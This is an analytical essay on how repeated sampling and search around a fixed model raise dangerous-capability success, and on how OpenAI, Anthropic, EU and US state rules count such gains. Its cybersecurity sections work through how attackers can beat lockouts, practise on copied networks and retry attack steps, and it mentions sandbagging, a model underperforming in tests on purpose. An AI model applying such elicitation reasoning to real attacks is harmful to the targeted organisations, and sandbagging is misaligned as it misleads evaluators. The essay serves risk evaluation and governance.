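A verifier that accepts 1 percent of wrong answers is almost as good as a perfect one when the search generates ten answers, but with 300 it halves the chance of success. The rate of wrong acceptances has to be well below p, the chance that a single answer is right, before a large search is worthwhile. A search for one-in-a-million successes therefore needs a verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Rejecting right answers does less harm. A verifier that rejects half of them but accepts no wrong ones only doubles the number of attempts needed.

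Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit on programming tasks. They let models resample until a program passed a short set of tests, then checked it against a much longer set. Among programs that passed the short set, those from weaker models failed the longer set more often. A weak model can't catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it gets, if its accepted programs are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong programs, since bugs do harm in real use, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, and programs accepted for them are more likely to be wrong. They also warn that this effect is hidden when the same tests are used both to select programs and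 to grade them. The 56 percent that Brown and colleagues report for software repairs has this weakness.

A stronger model's accepted programs can be right more often even when the tests miss a larger share of its mistakes. Iyengar found that on one set of programming tasks, the tests accepted 31 percent of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5 percent of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. A verifier's error rate with one model is therefore a poor guide to its error rate with the next. Stronger models make more plausible mistakes, but they make fewer of them. If GPT-4o were right 90 percent of the time and Vicuna 10 percent, 97 percent of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be right, against 88 percent of Vicuna's.

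Verifiers outside mathematics are rarely close to perfect. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests miss unusual cases, and even checkers for mathematics often recognise only some of the valid answers. These errors limit a searcher who has to commit to one answer. But someone who can try the accepted answers one after another, and see which works, needs only two tries on average when half of them are right. How much search helps with a dangerous task therefore depends on how much the attacker loses by trying a wrong answer.

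### Comparing the domains

The table compares the domains by how an attacker or researcher would score an attempt and what happens after a failure.

| Domain | Verifier | Cost of a score | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, on a copy of the target | Whether the attack worked | Low | Reset the copy and try again |
| Hacking, on a live system | The system's response | Low, but with a risk of detection | The system may block the attacker |
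| AI research | A training run and a test | From minutes of computing to very large runs | Start another run |
| Biology and chemistry | A laboratory test, or a computer prediction | High in the laboratory, low on a computer | Spend more time and materials |
| Persuasion | People's responses | Many people for each message | The same people have already heard a message |

### Cybersecurity

Hacking comes closest to the conditions of the mathematical searches. Wei and colleagues point out that success is usually obvious, because the attacker gains access or obtains a secret, and that the money at stake can justify a large computing budget. They distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets where failed attempts have lasting effects. An attacker who studies a program on their own computer can restore it after each failure and try thousands of times. But an attacker can't do this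 with a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. For targets that can't be reset, they set k to 1 and assume that the attacker practises elsewhere and then attacks once.

Real systems often fall between these extremes. If each failed attempt has a chance d of locking the attacker out permanently, Iyengar's formula applies with d in place of f, because a lockout ends the search just as a wrong answer does. With p = 1 percent and d = 10 percent, an attacker with unlimited attempts has a 9 percent chance of success (last column of the earlier table). With d = 1 percent, the chance is about 50 percent.

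An attacker has two ways around this limit. They can gather information about the target and build a copy to practise on, although any difference between the copy and the real system acts as an error in the verifier. A criminal who will accept any victim can also repeat the attack on other organisations, which a spy with one target can't do. If the attacker has an independent 1 percent chance against each of 300 organisations, the chance of breaking into at least one is 95 percent.

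OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers both finding unknown flaws in software and carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets. Search should help much more with finding flaws, because an attacker can look for them on a private copy of the software, while a whole attack usually means facing a live system.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the second kind of ability on ranges, which are simulated company networks. In one round of tests, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who could reset the network and try five times would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 30 percent for a single attempt. The chance against a well-defended company is probably lower, because the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

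A long task is also much easier to search when someone can check it piece by piece. Another range, "The Last Ones", consists of a 32-step attack. If each step works 90 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds on 3.4 percent of attempts, and running it twice from the beginning raises the chance only to 6.7 percent. If the attacker can see that a step has failed and repeat it once without being noticed, each step works 99 percent of the time and the whole attack succeeds 72 percent of the time.

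Larger budgets help on these tasks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that performance rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute used, with no sign of levelling off. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 percent of a set of narrower hacking tasks only with budgets of ten million tokens or more. But in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, performance eventually levels off for models from every release period, and a tenfold saving in training compute requires about 25 times as much compute during use. These findings are compatible if the hacking tests stopped before the plateau. Even a straight line against a logarithm means that each further gain takes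 several times as much compute as the last.

McFadyen and colleagues found that it also matters how the attacker uses the token budget. Splitting it among independent attempts helped most with questions that a model answers without tools, and least with tasks in a software environment where the model's changes persist during a run. On tasks of the second kind, one long attempt may make better use of the same tokens, because the model can build on its progress and correct mistakes.

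The newest models weaken the protection that live systems get from recording failed attacks. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into a hardened range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An attacker with either newer model would have little need for repeated attempts on that range, and repetition didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol in the runs AISI tried. GPT-6 Astra still fails on many harder targets. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the highest level. Search might help most on challenges like these, where success is rare but may be possible.

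### AI research

Research on AI also suits search, at least when researchers can measure the result numerically. They can try again after a failed training run and score each outcome with a standard test. Kramár and colleagues searched for better probes this way, training each design and counting how often it missed an attack or flagged a harmless request. Probes are small classifiers that take little compute to train, so a search could score thousands of designs.

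The cost of search rises quickly with the size of what is being trained. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes mostly on short texts, although the finished probes also had to work on long ones. Training on long texts would have cost more than ten times as much and made the search much more expensive. Nobody could afford to train a leading language model in full for every candidate, so any search has to score small versions, which are imperfect verifiers because the ranking may not hold at full size. Some improvements, such as the faster operation that AlphaEvolve found for training Gemini, avoid this problem because researchers can measure them directly.

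Safety frameworks are concerned with AI that rapidly improves itself. This involves tuning parts that have a clear score, but a person or system also has to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when a metric no longer measures what it was meant to. Search may speed up the tuning a great deal without helping much with these judgments.

### Biology, chemistry and persuasion

In biology and chemistry, the reliable verifier is usually a laboratory test. If each round of testing took a week, 300 rounds in sequence would take almost six years. Running tests in parallel saves time but requires more equipment, materials and trained people, all of which are harder to hide than a computer program.

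Although less accurate than a laboratory test, a computer prediction is faster and can save work. If 1 percent of candidates in an ordinary research project are good, and a prediction passes all of these along with 10 percent of the bad ones, a laboratory needs about 11 tests per success instead of 100. But a search changes the candidates by favouring whatever scores well, including designs that score well because the prediction is wrong about them. The error rate may therefore be much higher among evolved candidates than among ordinary ones.

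Many of the relevant thresholds also concern help for people with little training. As Kramár and colleagues quote it, Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Such people often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, so a hundred different answers may help them no more than one. McFadyen and colleagues found that independent attempts helped on medical and expert-knowledge questions, but their graders knew the answers. An expert who can discard most of the bad answers would gain more from search than a novice, so search may add least for the people this threshold describes.

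AISI suggests that extra compute helps less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. Its closest evidence comes from a set of medical conversations, on which every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. This is only weak evidence about weapons, because giving medical advice is a very different task.

Persuasion shows most clearly what happens when people are the verifier, though it is not among the three areas on which the frameworks largely agree. Suppose that one message changes the minds of 10 percent of its readers and another 11 percent. Under the usual statistical standards, telling them apart takes about 15,000 readers for each message. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run had 150 candidates, and testing that many messages on 15,000 readers each would take more than two million people. A search could accept weaker evidence and drop bad messages early, but it would still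 need a large audience. It also couldn't return readers to their original state once they had heard an argument. A company with millions of users could run such a search far more easily than an individual, though it might end up measuring clicks rather than changes of mind.

### From mathematics to weapons

Search's successes in mathematics are a poor guide to what it can do for weapons. An arrangement of circles is finished once a computer has checked it, but a weapon design is only one step towards a working weapon. Mathematicians also chose these problems partly because solutions could be scored exactly. Even then, the searches by Georgiev and colleagues went wrong when the scoring function had a loophole. In a physical project, such an error might be noticed only after months of work.

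The reply is that more and more tasks can be scored. Google used a simulator when it searched for a better way to assign jobs to machines, and an AI judge can grade work for which nobody has written a test. A project that is hard to score as a whole may also have parts that are easy to score. On this view, the boundary between tasks that are easy to score, such as mathematics, and tasks that are hard to score, such as weapons development, will keep moving as simulators and judges improve.

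Iyengar's results on AI judges give this reply only partial support. On a set of science questions with 64 candidate answers each, taking the majority of nine judgements rather than one raised success by 4.8 points. On mathematics questions it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges. Adding judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. A score that combined many judges and scoring models reached 86 to 93 percent success on the mathematics questions but only about 43 percent on the science questions, worse than a single judge.

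A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate depends even more on the accuracy of its judge or simulator. Iyengar shows that, as the number of candidates grows, success depends on how accurate the verifier is for the highest scores, and average accuracy is a poor guide to that. A new simulator therefore lets someone search more tasks, but the gain is real only if high scores still correspond to real success under heavy search. Checking this requires trusted results from outside the simulator, which for biological and chemical weapons would come from experiments that a responsible evaluator can't run.

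## What safety frameworks and laws now count

Most safety frameworks count gains from search, but only through general promises about how the developer will test its models. The main laws determine which models they cover by training compute, and rely largely on the same frameworks for testing. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A vague clause in a company's policy can therefore shape what a law requires.

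### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on April 15, 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI aims to test for everything the adversary in its threat model could extract from a model. It uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model for the test, since attackers could do the same.

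A search program is a kind of scaffold, so this promise covers search. It's less clear how much search it covers, because the best scaffold may not be the one an adversary would use. AlphaEvolve might be the best system for some task, but its code isn't public. OpenAI describes its measures as approximating the high end of what threat actors would do, which suggests that evaluators need only search as much as an adversary would. But the framework doesn't specify how many attempts or what budget to assume for the adversary. On the sorting puzzle, an evaluator who allowed ten attempts would find a 10 percent chance of success, one who allowed 500 would find 99 percent, and both could claim to have followed the framework.

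The word "presently" limits the test to methods that already exist. OpenAI partly makes up for this by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, since scaffolds keep improving. It promises to allow for this uncertainty but doesn't say by how much. It also watches for new elicitation methods and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", with no schedule. The framework is more definite about sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real conditions. OpenAI plans to overcome that problem or use a conservative upper bound on the model's results, but it has no such rule for scaffolds that don't exist yet.

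The thresholds also allow for help from outside the model. The Critical level for cybersecurity covers a "tool-augmented model" that develops zero-day exploits, and the one for biology covers a model that someone can connect to laboratory equipment to complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat. Both require this to happen without human intervention, and it isn't obvious how that condition applies to search. In an evolutionary search, a person sets up the loop, which may then run unattended for days. A successful search counts towards the threshold if the condition applies only to the run, but hardly any search would count if it also applies to the set-up. When OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, it described the threshold as what the model can do "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. Under that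 description, the result of a search would still count if a person had written the scoring function.

Under the other condition for the Critical level in cybersecurity, the model gets only a high-level goal. This condition is harder to meet with search, because someone who supplies a seed program and a scoring function has supplied much more than a goal.

OpenAI sets the High level for biology differently, by comparing what novices can do with the model's help to what they could do with the tools available in 2021. AlphaEvolve and its open-source copies came later, so OpenAI can't discount their contribution as something attackers already had.

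OpenAI also lists changes that can lead it to reassess a model. They include a new agent that substantially advances the frontier, and a major change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding significant features. All of these are OpenAI's own actions. If someone outside OpenAI builds a search program around an unchanged model, the only clause that clearly applies is OpenAI's promise to watch for new methods and reassess as needed.

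OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's official framework under SB 53 and as its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. It covers models that meet the laws' definitions, which depend on training compute, while the Preparedness Framework has no such condition. It also covers smaller disasters, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

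In the newer framework, OpenAI repeats that a single test gives only a lower bound and says it will include "appropriate safety margins". For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold, which could include a new search method if OpenAI thought to list it. But the section on risk assessment promises only "state-of-the-art" evaluations and leaves out the phrase about the best available scaffolds. OpenAI's most specific promise about search is therefore in its voluntary framework, not the one it wrote for regulators, although it calls the voluntary one the foundation of its approach.

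In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was under way. The April 2025 version still seems to be in use, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, sorts its results by the same three areas and the same High and Critical levels. The August announcement covers monitoring, alignment and the security of research environments, but not how many attempts or how much money a test should allow.

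### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, specified using 1 percent of compute for elicitation, keeping a sixfold buffer and testing every three months, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The buffer was in effective compute, which measures an improvement by the extra training compute that would have produced it. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below a threshold.

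These numbers did not guarantee a thorough test. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had left out basic methods such as best-of-N. In this method, about the simplest form of search, the evaluator draws N answers and keeps the best. The evaluations in one domain were also not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be small and explained that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

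In the same month, Anthropic replaced these numbers with a requirement to make a reasoned case. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1 of March 2025, required the company to show that each model that needed full testing was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

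This test dealt with search more directly than anything in OpenAI's frameworks, because it specified who had to be able to use a method and when the method had to be known. "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. OpenEvolve meets this description because its code is public and its searches were cheap, but AlphaEvolve does not. An attack that depended on building a detailed copy of a company's network might also fail to meet it, because the copy could count as custom infrastructure.

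The policy excluded "surprising" advances, so evaluators had to count foreseeable methods. In March 2025, an evaluator might reasonably have called a system as strong as AlphaEvolve a surprising advance. By the end of that year, open-source copies were available, and the same evaluator would have had to include them. A model's standing under the policy could therefore change even if its weights did not.

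Other clauses in version 2.1 supported this test. Researchers had to try to get dangerous results from the model with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers, and to consider scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to forecast informally how much widely available methods would improve before the next round of testing. A new round was due once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no measure of how much the methods had improved. The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, and it listed better prompting and scaffolding among the methods that could require a retest.

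The policy became harder to apply as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would like. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy. The thresholds are now part of a set of recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic no longer commits to following if other companies don't. The policy separately lists the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do.

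Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, does not contain the test about surprising advances, and the phrase "post-training enhancements" now appears only in its changelog. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Readers have to infer what the policy still implies about search from the wording of the thresholds.

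Several of them refer to "AI systems" where version 2.1 listed only abilities. "System" usually means a model and the software around it, which would include a search program. But the policy also uses "model" in the same passages, so the wording is weak evidence that Anthropic meant to count search.

The policy's descriptions of the attackers are more informative. For known chemical and biological weapons, the threshold still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. For new weapons, it concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. Such a team could easily afford any of the mathematics searches with a published cost. It would still need a verifier, and the policy gives no guidance on whether evaluators should assume it has one.

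For automated AI research, the policy sets an explicit cost limit. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". If the staff cost $100 million a year, a model that needed $400 million of computing to do all their work would count, but one that needed $1 billion would not. The limit would exclude a search that matched the researchers only by generating so many candidates that it cost more than this. But it covers replacing the whole staff, so it doesn't show how to judge an expensive search that solves one important problem.

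Anthropic would also consider the threshold reached if AI progress became twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, and automated research was plausibly responsible for much of the change. This test doesn't separate a model from the search program around it, so searches like the one that shortened Gemini's training would count if they became common and powerful enough to affect the pace of progress. The July revision added that the threshold isn't crossed if progress stays at the same overall rate, even if it would have slowed dramatically without AI. Gains from search that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere would therefore not count.

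Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all publicly deployed models, including older ones whose weights haven't changed. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model or finds that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks. If someone outside the company discovers a better search method, that alone doesn't require an extra analysis, so the discovery could wait until the next report.

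### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, resembled Anthropic's early policy. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions, including the one from September 2025, instead describe giving the model suitable scaffolding and other additions during tests, so that the results also reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. This comes close to counting search explicitly, because which systems are likely depends on what outsiders will do, not on what the developer sells. But the framework lets Google DeepMind decide which systems are likely, and sets no number of attempts or budget for them.

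Meta's February 2025 framework instead rated a model's risk as critical if the model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. That standard could exclude many gains from search, because it would count only what search could achieve with Meta's model and not with the alternatives. If the same search program worked equally well around several companies' models, none of them would uniquely enable the result.

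### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The total includes computing used to improve the model before release, such as for generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, but not the computing that customers use afterwards. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its autonomy and the tools it can use. Search could therefore help bring a smaller model under these duties, but only if the Commission designated it.

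The testing rules in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, cover search more plainly than any other rule now in force. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Under its principles, a developer should consider the software that others may foreseeably integrate the model into, and the computing resources available when the model runs. A search program is software of this kind, and running it for longer uses more of those resources.

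The code also sets standards for elicitation. Developers must use methods that are at least state of the art, such as adjusting the amount of computing during the test, building scaffolds, adding tools and fine-tuning. Where misuse is the concern, they must treat the elicitation that misuse actors could realistically carry out as a minimum for the test. Their elicitation must also match how they expect people to use the model, including its integration into other systems. Like OpenAI's framework, the code doesn't specify a number of attempts or a budget.

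Under the code, a developer must include a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. It must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through new tools or more computing during use. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months.

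Separate Commission guidelines cover when someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Search doesn't train the model, so a person could use any amount of compute for it without crossing this threshold. The original developer keeps its duties, and the person who built the search program takes on none of them under this rule.

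### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have counted search around a model. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It extended developers' duties to "covered model derivatives", which included copies of the model combined with other software. It also defined post-training modifications to include giving a model tools or building it into other software, and it required developers to explain how their tests assessed the risks of these modifications.

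Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The bill set no equivalent threshold for search, so if someone else had spent $50 million on a search around the unchanged model, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over the combination. But the bill excluded harm from combined software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it. Newsom objected to the threshold based on size and cost, which he thought could give false reassurance because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He did not single out the rule on derivatives.

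SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the compute threshold at 10^26 operations but drops the definition of derivatives. The total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds and assesses whether its models have reached them. It must also follow that framework or risk a civil penalty. The law sets no standard for elicitation, so the framework determines whether the company must count search. A developer could face a penalty for leaving out the best available scaffolds only if it had promised to use them.

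SB 53 mentions outside software only to limit what counts as a catastrophic risk. As in SB 1047, harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exception would rarely apply to the searches described so far, because the model wrote the programs that solved the problem. It might apply if ordinary code did most of the computation, as when one call to a model set off a search through millions of mathematical objects. The law provides no method for dividing the credit in such cases.

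New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that dealt with search more directly. It required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could increase the risk of critical harm by running the model with more computing resources or combining it with other software. Together, those two conditions describe external search almost exactly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The June text therefore shows that a legislature can write such a requirement, but it is weaker evidence of what New York now requires.

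### Why limits on training miss search

Lawmakers have good reasons to use training compute as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and it spares small companies from rules meant for the largest models. But it doesn't capture what people can gain by running search around a finished model. In the sorting puzzle, extra attempts turn near-certain failure into near-certain success without changing training compute.

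The training-compute threshold matters most for models just below it. Suppose one model used 2×10^26 operations in training and another used 2×10^25. SB 53 covers only the larger one. On tasks where MIRI's estimate of the trade-off holds, users of the smaller model could match the larger one by using about 25 times as much computing on each problem, and SB 53 would not require any developer to test for this.

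A limit on pretraining loss would have the same blind spot. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

where T is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. This number may follow a model's general ability more closely than training compute does, because it also reflects better data and better training methods. But the formula depends only on the weights and the test text. It has no term for the number of attempts, the verifier or the scaffold, so no amount of search can change it.

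Reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with search, but it changes the model's weights. A developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. A model can improve greatly this way after pretraining, and a limit that applied only to the loss at the end of pretraining would miss that improvement, just as it would miss gains from search. Such a case shows a weakness in loss limits but is not evidence about frozen models. A measure of training compute can include reinforcement learning, as SB 53's does, but search changes neither training compute nor pretraining loss.

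Search and training can also alternate. An attacker with an open-weight model could run a search, train the model on its successful attempts, as Wei and colleagues did with their hacking agent, and search again. Training on as few examples as they used would add little to the total compute, and nobody would have to report it.

### Comparing the documents

The table shows what each document specifies about a test. "Not stated" means the developer decides. SB 1047 never became law, and the RAISE Act entry describes the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

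| Document | Scaffolds | Attempts | Budget | Methods found later | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Best available at the time | Not stated | Not stated | Any single test is a lower bound | As needed |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Lower bound, with safety margins | May take place after release, no schedule |
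| Anthropic, version 2.1, March 2025 | Those a realistic attacker could use | Not stated | That of a moderately resourced group | Counted unless surprising | After six months of new methods or a fourfold gain in effective compute |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Up to five times staff costs for automated research; millions of dollars for new weapons | Not stated | Risk Report every three to six months |
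| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | State of the art, and at least those of realistic misuse actors | Not stated | Not stated | Safety margin for later improvements | After material changes, and generally every six months for the most capable models |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yearly review of the framework |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Combination with other software | Not stated, but more computing counts | Not stated | Not stated | Yearly review of the safety protocol |
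| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Combination with other software | Not stated | Not stated | Tests must address later modifications | Yearly review of procedures |

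## Deciding how much of a gain belongs to the model

Many gains from search need both a good model and a good search. A developer can object to counting these gains because the model failed the developer's test, and other people wrote the search program, supplied the verifier and paid for the attempts. But the same search might also have failed with a worse model. An evaluator therefore needs a way to work out what the model contributed, and also has to decide how much that matters.

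### Arguments for counting

Thresholds are meant to prevent harm, and harm depends on what people can do with a model. An attack that takes down a company's network does the same damage whether it succeeds on the first attempt or the three-hundredth. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected amount of harm from an AI system's behaviour over a set period. On this definition, risk isn't a property of the model alone, because it can change with the computing resources or the conditions of use while the model stays the same.

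Harm also depends on laptops, internet connections and textbooks, so this argument alone would justify capability thresholds for those too, which nobody sets. A rule aimed at the developer makes sense only if the developer's model made a real difference to what the search achieved.

The methods are also public, so attackers will have them whether or not the developer tests with them. Wei and colleagues argue that even unsophisticated attackers could benefit, because in the most effective method they tried, the attacker makes one extra call to the model after each failure, asking it to write a better prompt. This argument is strong for hacking, where success is usually obvious, but weaker for biology, because someone who downloads a public search program still has no accurate way to score the designs.

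American tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. Under negligence law, people must take reasonable care against physical injuries that they could foresee, according to LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024). Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may therefore have to consider foreseeable changes to their models. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for holding developers liable, and lists scaffolding and extra computing during use among the standard ways to enhance a model. Because these methods are so familiar, a developer could hardly claim that it didn't foresee them.

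But even if a search is foreseeable, it's still unclear how much of the result belongs to the model. A court would also have to decide whether the model caused the injury. Lior (2024) finds in *Holding AI Accountable* that legal scholars have largely avoided causation in AI cases because it is so hard to establish. Courts also judge one injury after it happens, while a developer has to apply a threshold before release.

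Liability can even discourage testing for dangerous abilities, because a developer that searches thoroughly and finds one creates evidence against itself, while one that never searched can say it didn't know. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits may deter developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that they investigate properly. A rule that specified how much search a test must include would remove much of the advantage of not searching.

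### Arguments against counting

With enough attempts, almost any model can succeed at almost any task. If each attempt costs a cent, a success costs $10,000 on average for a model with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, and $10 billion for one with a one-in-a-trillion chance. Even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write a working attack. If it chose from 50,000 tokens, it would produce one particular 100-token program about once in 10^470 attempts. Every model would cross a threshold that counted success after any number of attempts, so the threshold couldn't be used to decide which models to protect.

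A budget limit answers this objection. With $100, or 10,000 attempts, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt is almost certain to succeed, while a model with a one-in-a-million chance will succeed about 1 percent of the time. The objection therefore works only against counting whatever anyone could extract at any price.

A more serious objection is that the person who builds the search supplies the verifier and much of the knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues found that restating one mathematical problem improved the result about twenty times as much as any search on the original version had. If only a weapons specialist could write the scoring function for a weapon design, most of the dangerous knowledge might be in that function, and it would be odd to credit the model with that knowledge.

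On many tasks, though, recognising success takes far less knowledge than achieving it. Someone who could never open a safe can still see that it is open. So the fact that an attacker supplied the verifier doesn't show that the attacker could have done the work. An evaluator should include the verifier in the test only if the reference attacker could plausibly write or obtain it, because the attacker's contribution is then part of the threat that the threshold describes.

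The third objection is that if an older open-weight model could do as well on a dangerous task with the same search, restricting a new model would inconvenience its legitimate users and protect nobody. CodeEvolve, for example, beat AlphaEvolve's published circle-packing scores with an open-weight model at roughly a tenth of the cost of using closed models. The objection may hold for some tasks, but someone has to check. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically.

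Finally, testing with search would be a heavy burden for small developers. Computing for Wei and colleagues' experiment cost less than $36 per method, but they also needed a research team, a working agent and 90 usable tasks with known solutions. A large company can spread such costs over many models. For releases well below the frontier, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends simplified evaluation and self-governance.

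That solution is risky because search can make a model below the frontier perform like one much closer to it. Sharing the work would be better. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, and that regulators should try to avoid creating unnecessary work for smaller developers. For example, a public body could run the search around a strong open-weight model. If the model with search stayed well below the threshold, developers of clearly weaker models could rely on that result unless they had reason to think their model was unusually good at the task.

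### Comparing two models with and without search

Evaluators can measure what a new model contributes by running it and an older model on the same tasks, each with and without the same search. Here are some invented success rates.

| | Without search | With search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Newer model | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 10 points | 35 points | |

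A developer that tested only without search would report that the new model adds 10 points, but it adds 35 for anyone who has the search program. The 25-point difference is the interaction, the part of the improvement that appears only when the new model and the search program are used together.

The choice of scale affects how large the interaction looks. Adding search more than triples the newer model's contribution in points, but raises its performance relative to the older model only from 2 times as good to 2.4 times. Both descriptions are correct, but points are usually more relevant to a threshold because they measure how many more attacks would succeed.

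For a fair comparison, each model should get a prompt and scaffold that suit it, because a search program tuned for the newer model will make the older one look worse than it is. Budgets should usually be equal in money rather than in number of attempts, because a real attacker can spend the savings from a cheap model on more attempts. The older model should be the strongest one the attacker could already use, which may come from another company. Even a careful comparison needs a lot of data. If each of the four percentages came from 100 independent runs, the 95 percent margin of error on the 25-point interaction would be about 16 points either way.

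The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives one way to split the total improvement of 50 points. It considers every order in which the parts could arrive and averages what each part adds. Here there are only two orders, since either the newer model or the search can come first:

newer model's share = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 25) = 22.5

search's share = ½ × (25 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 27.5

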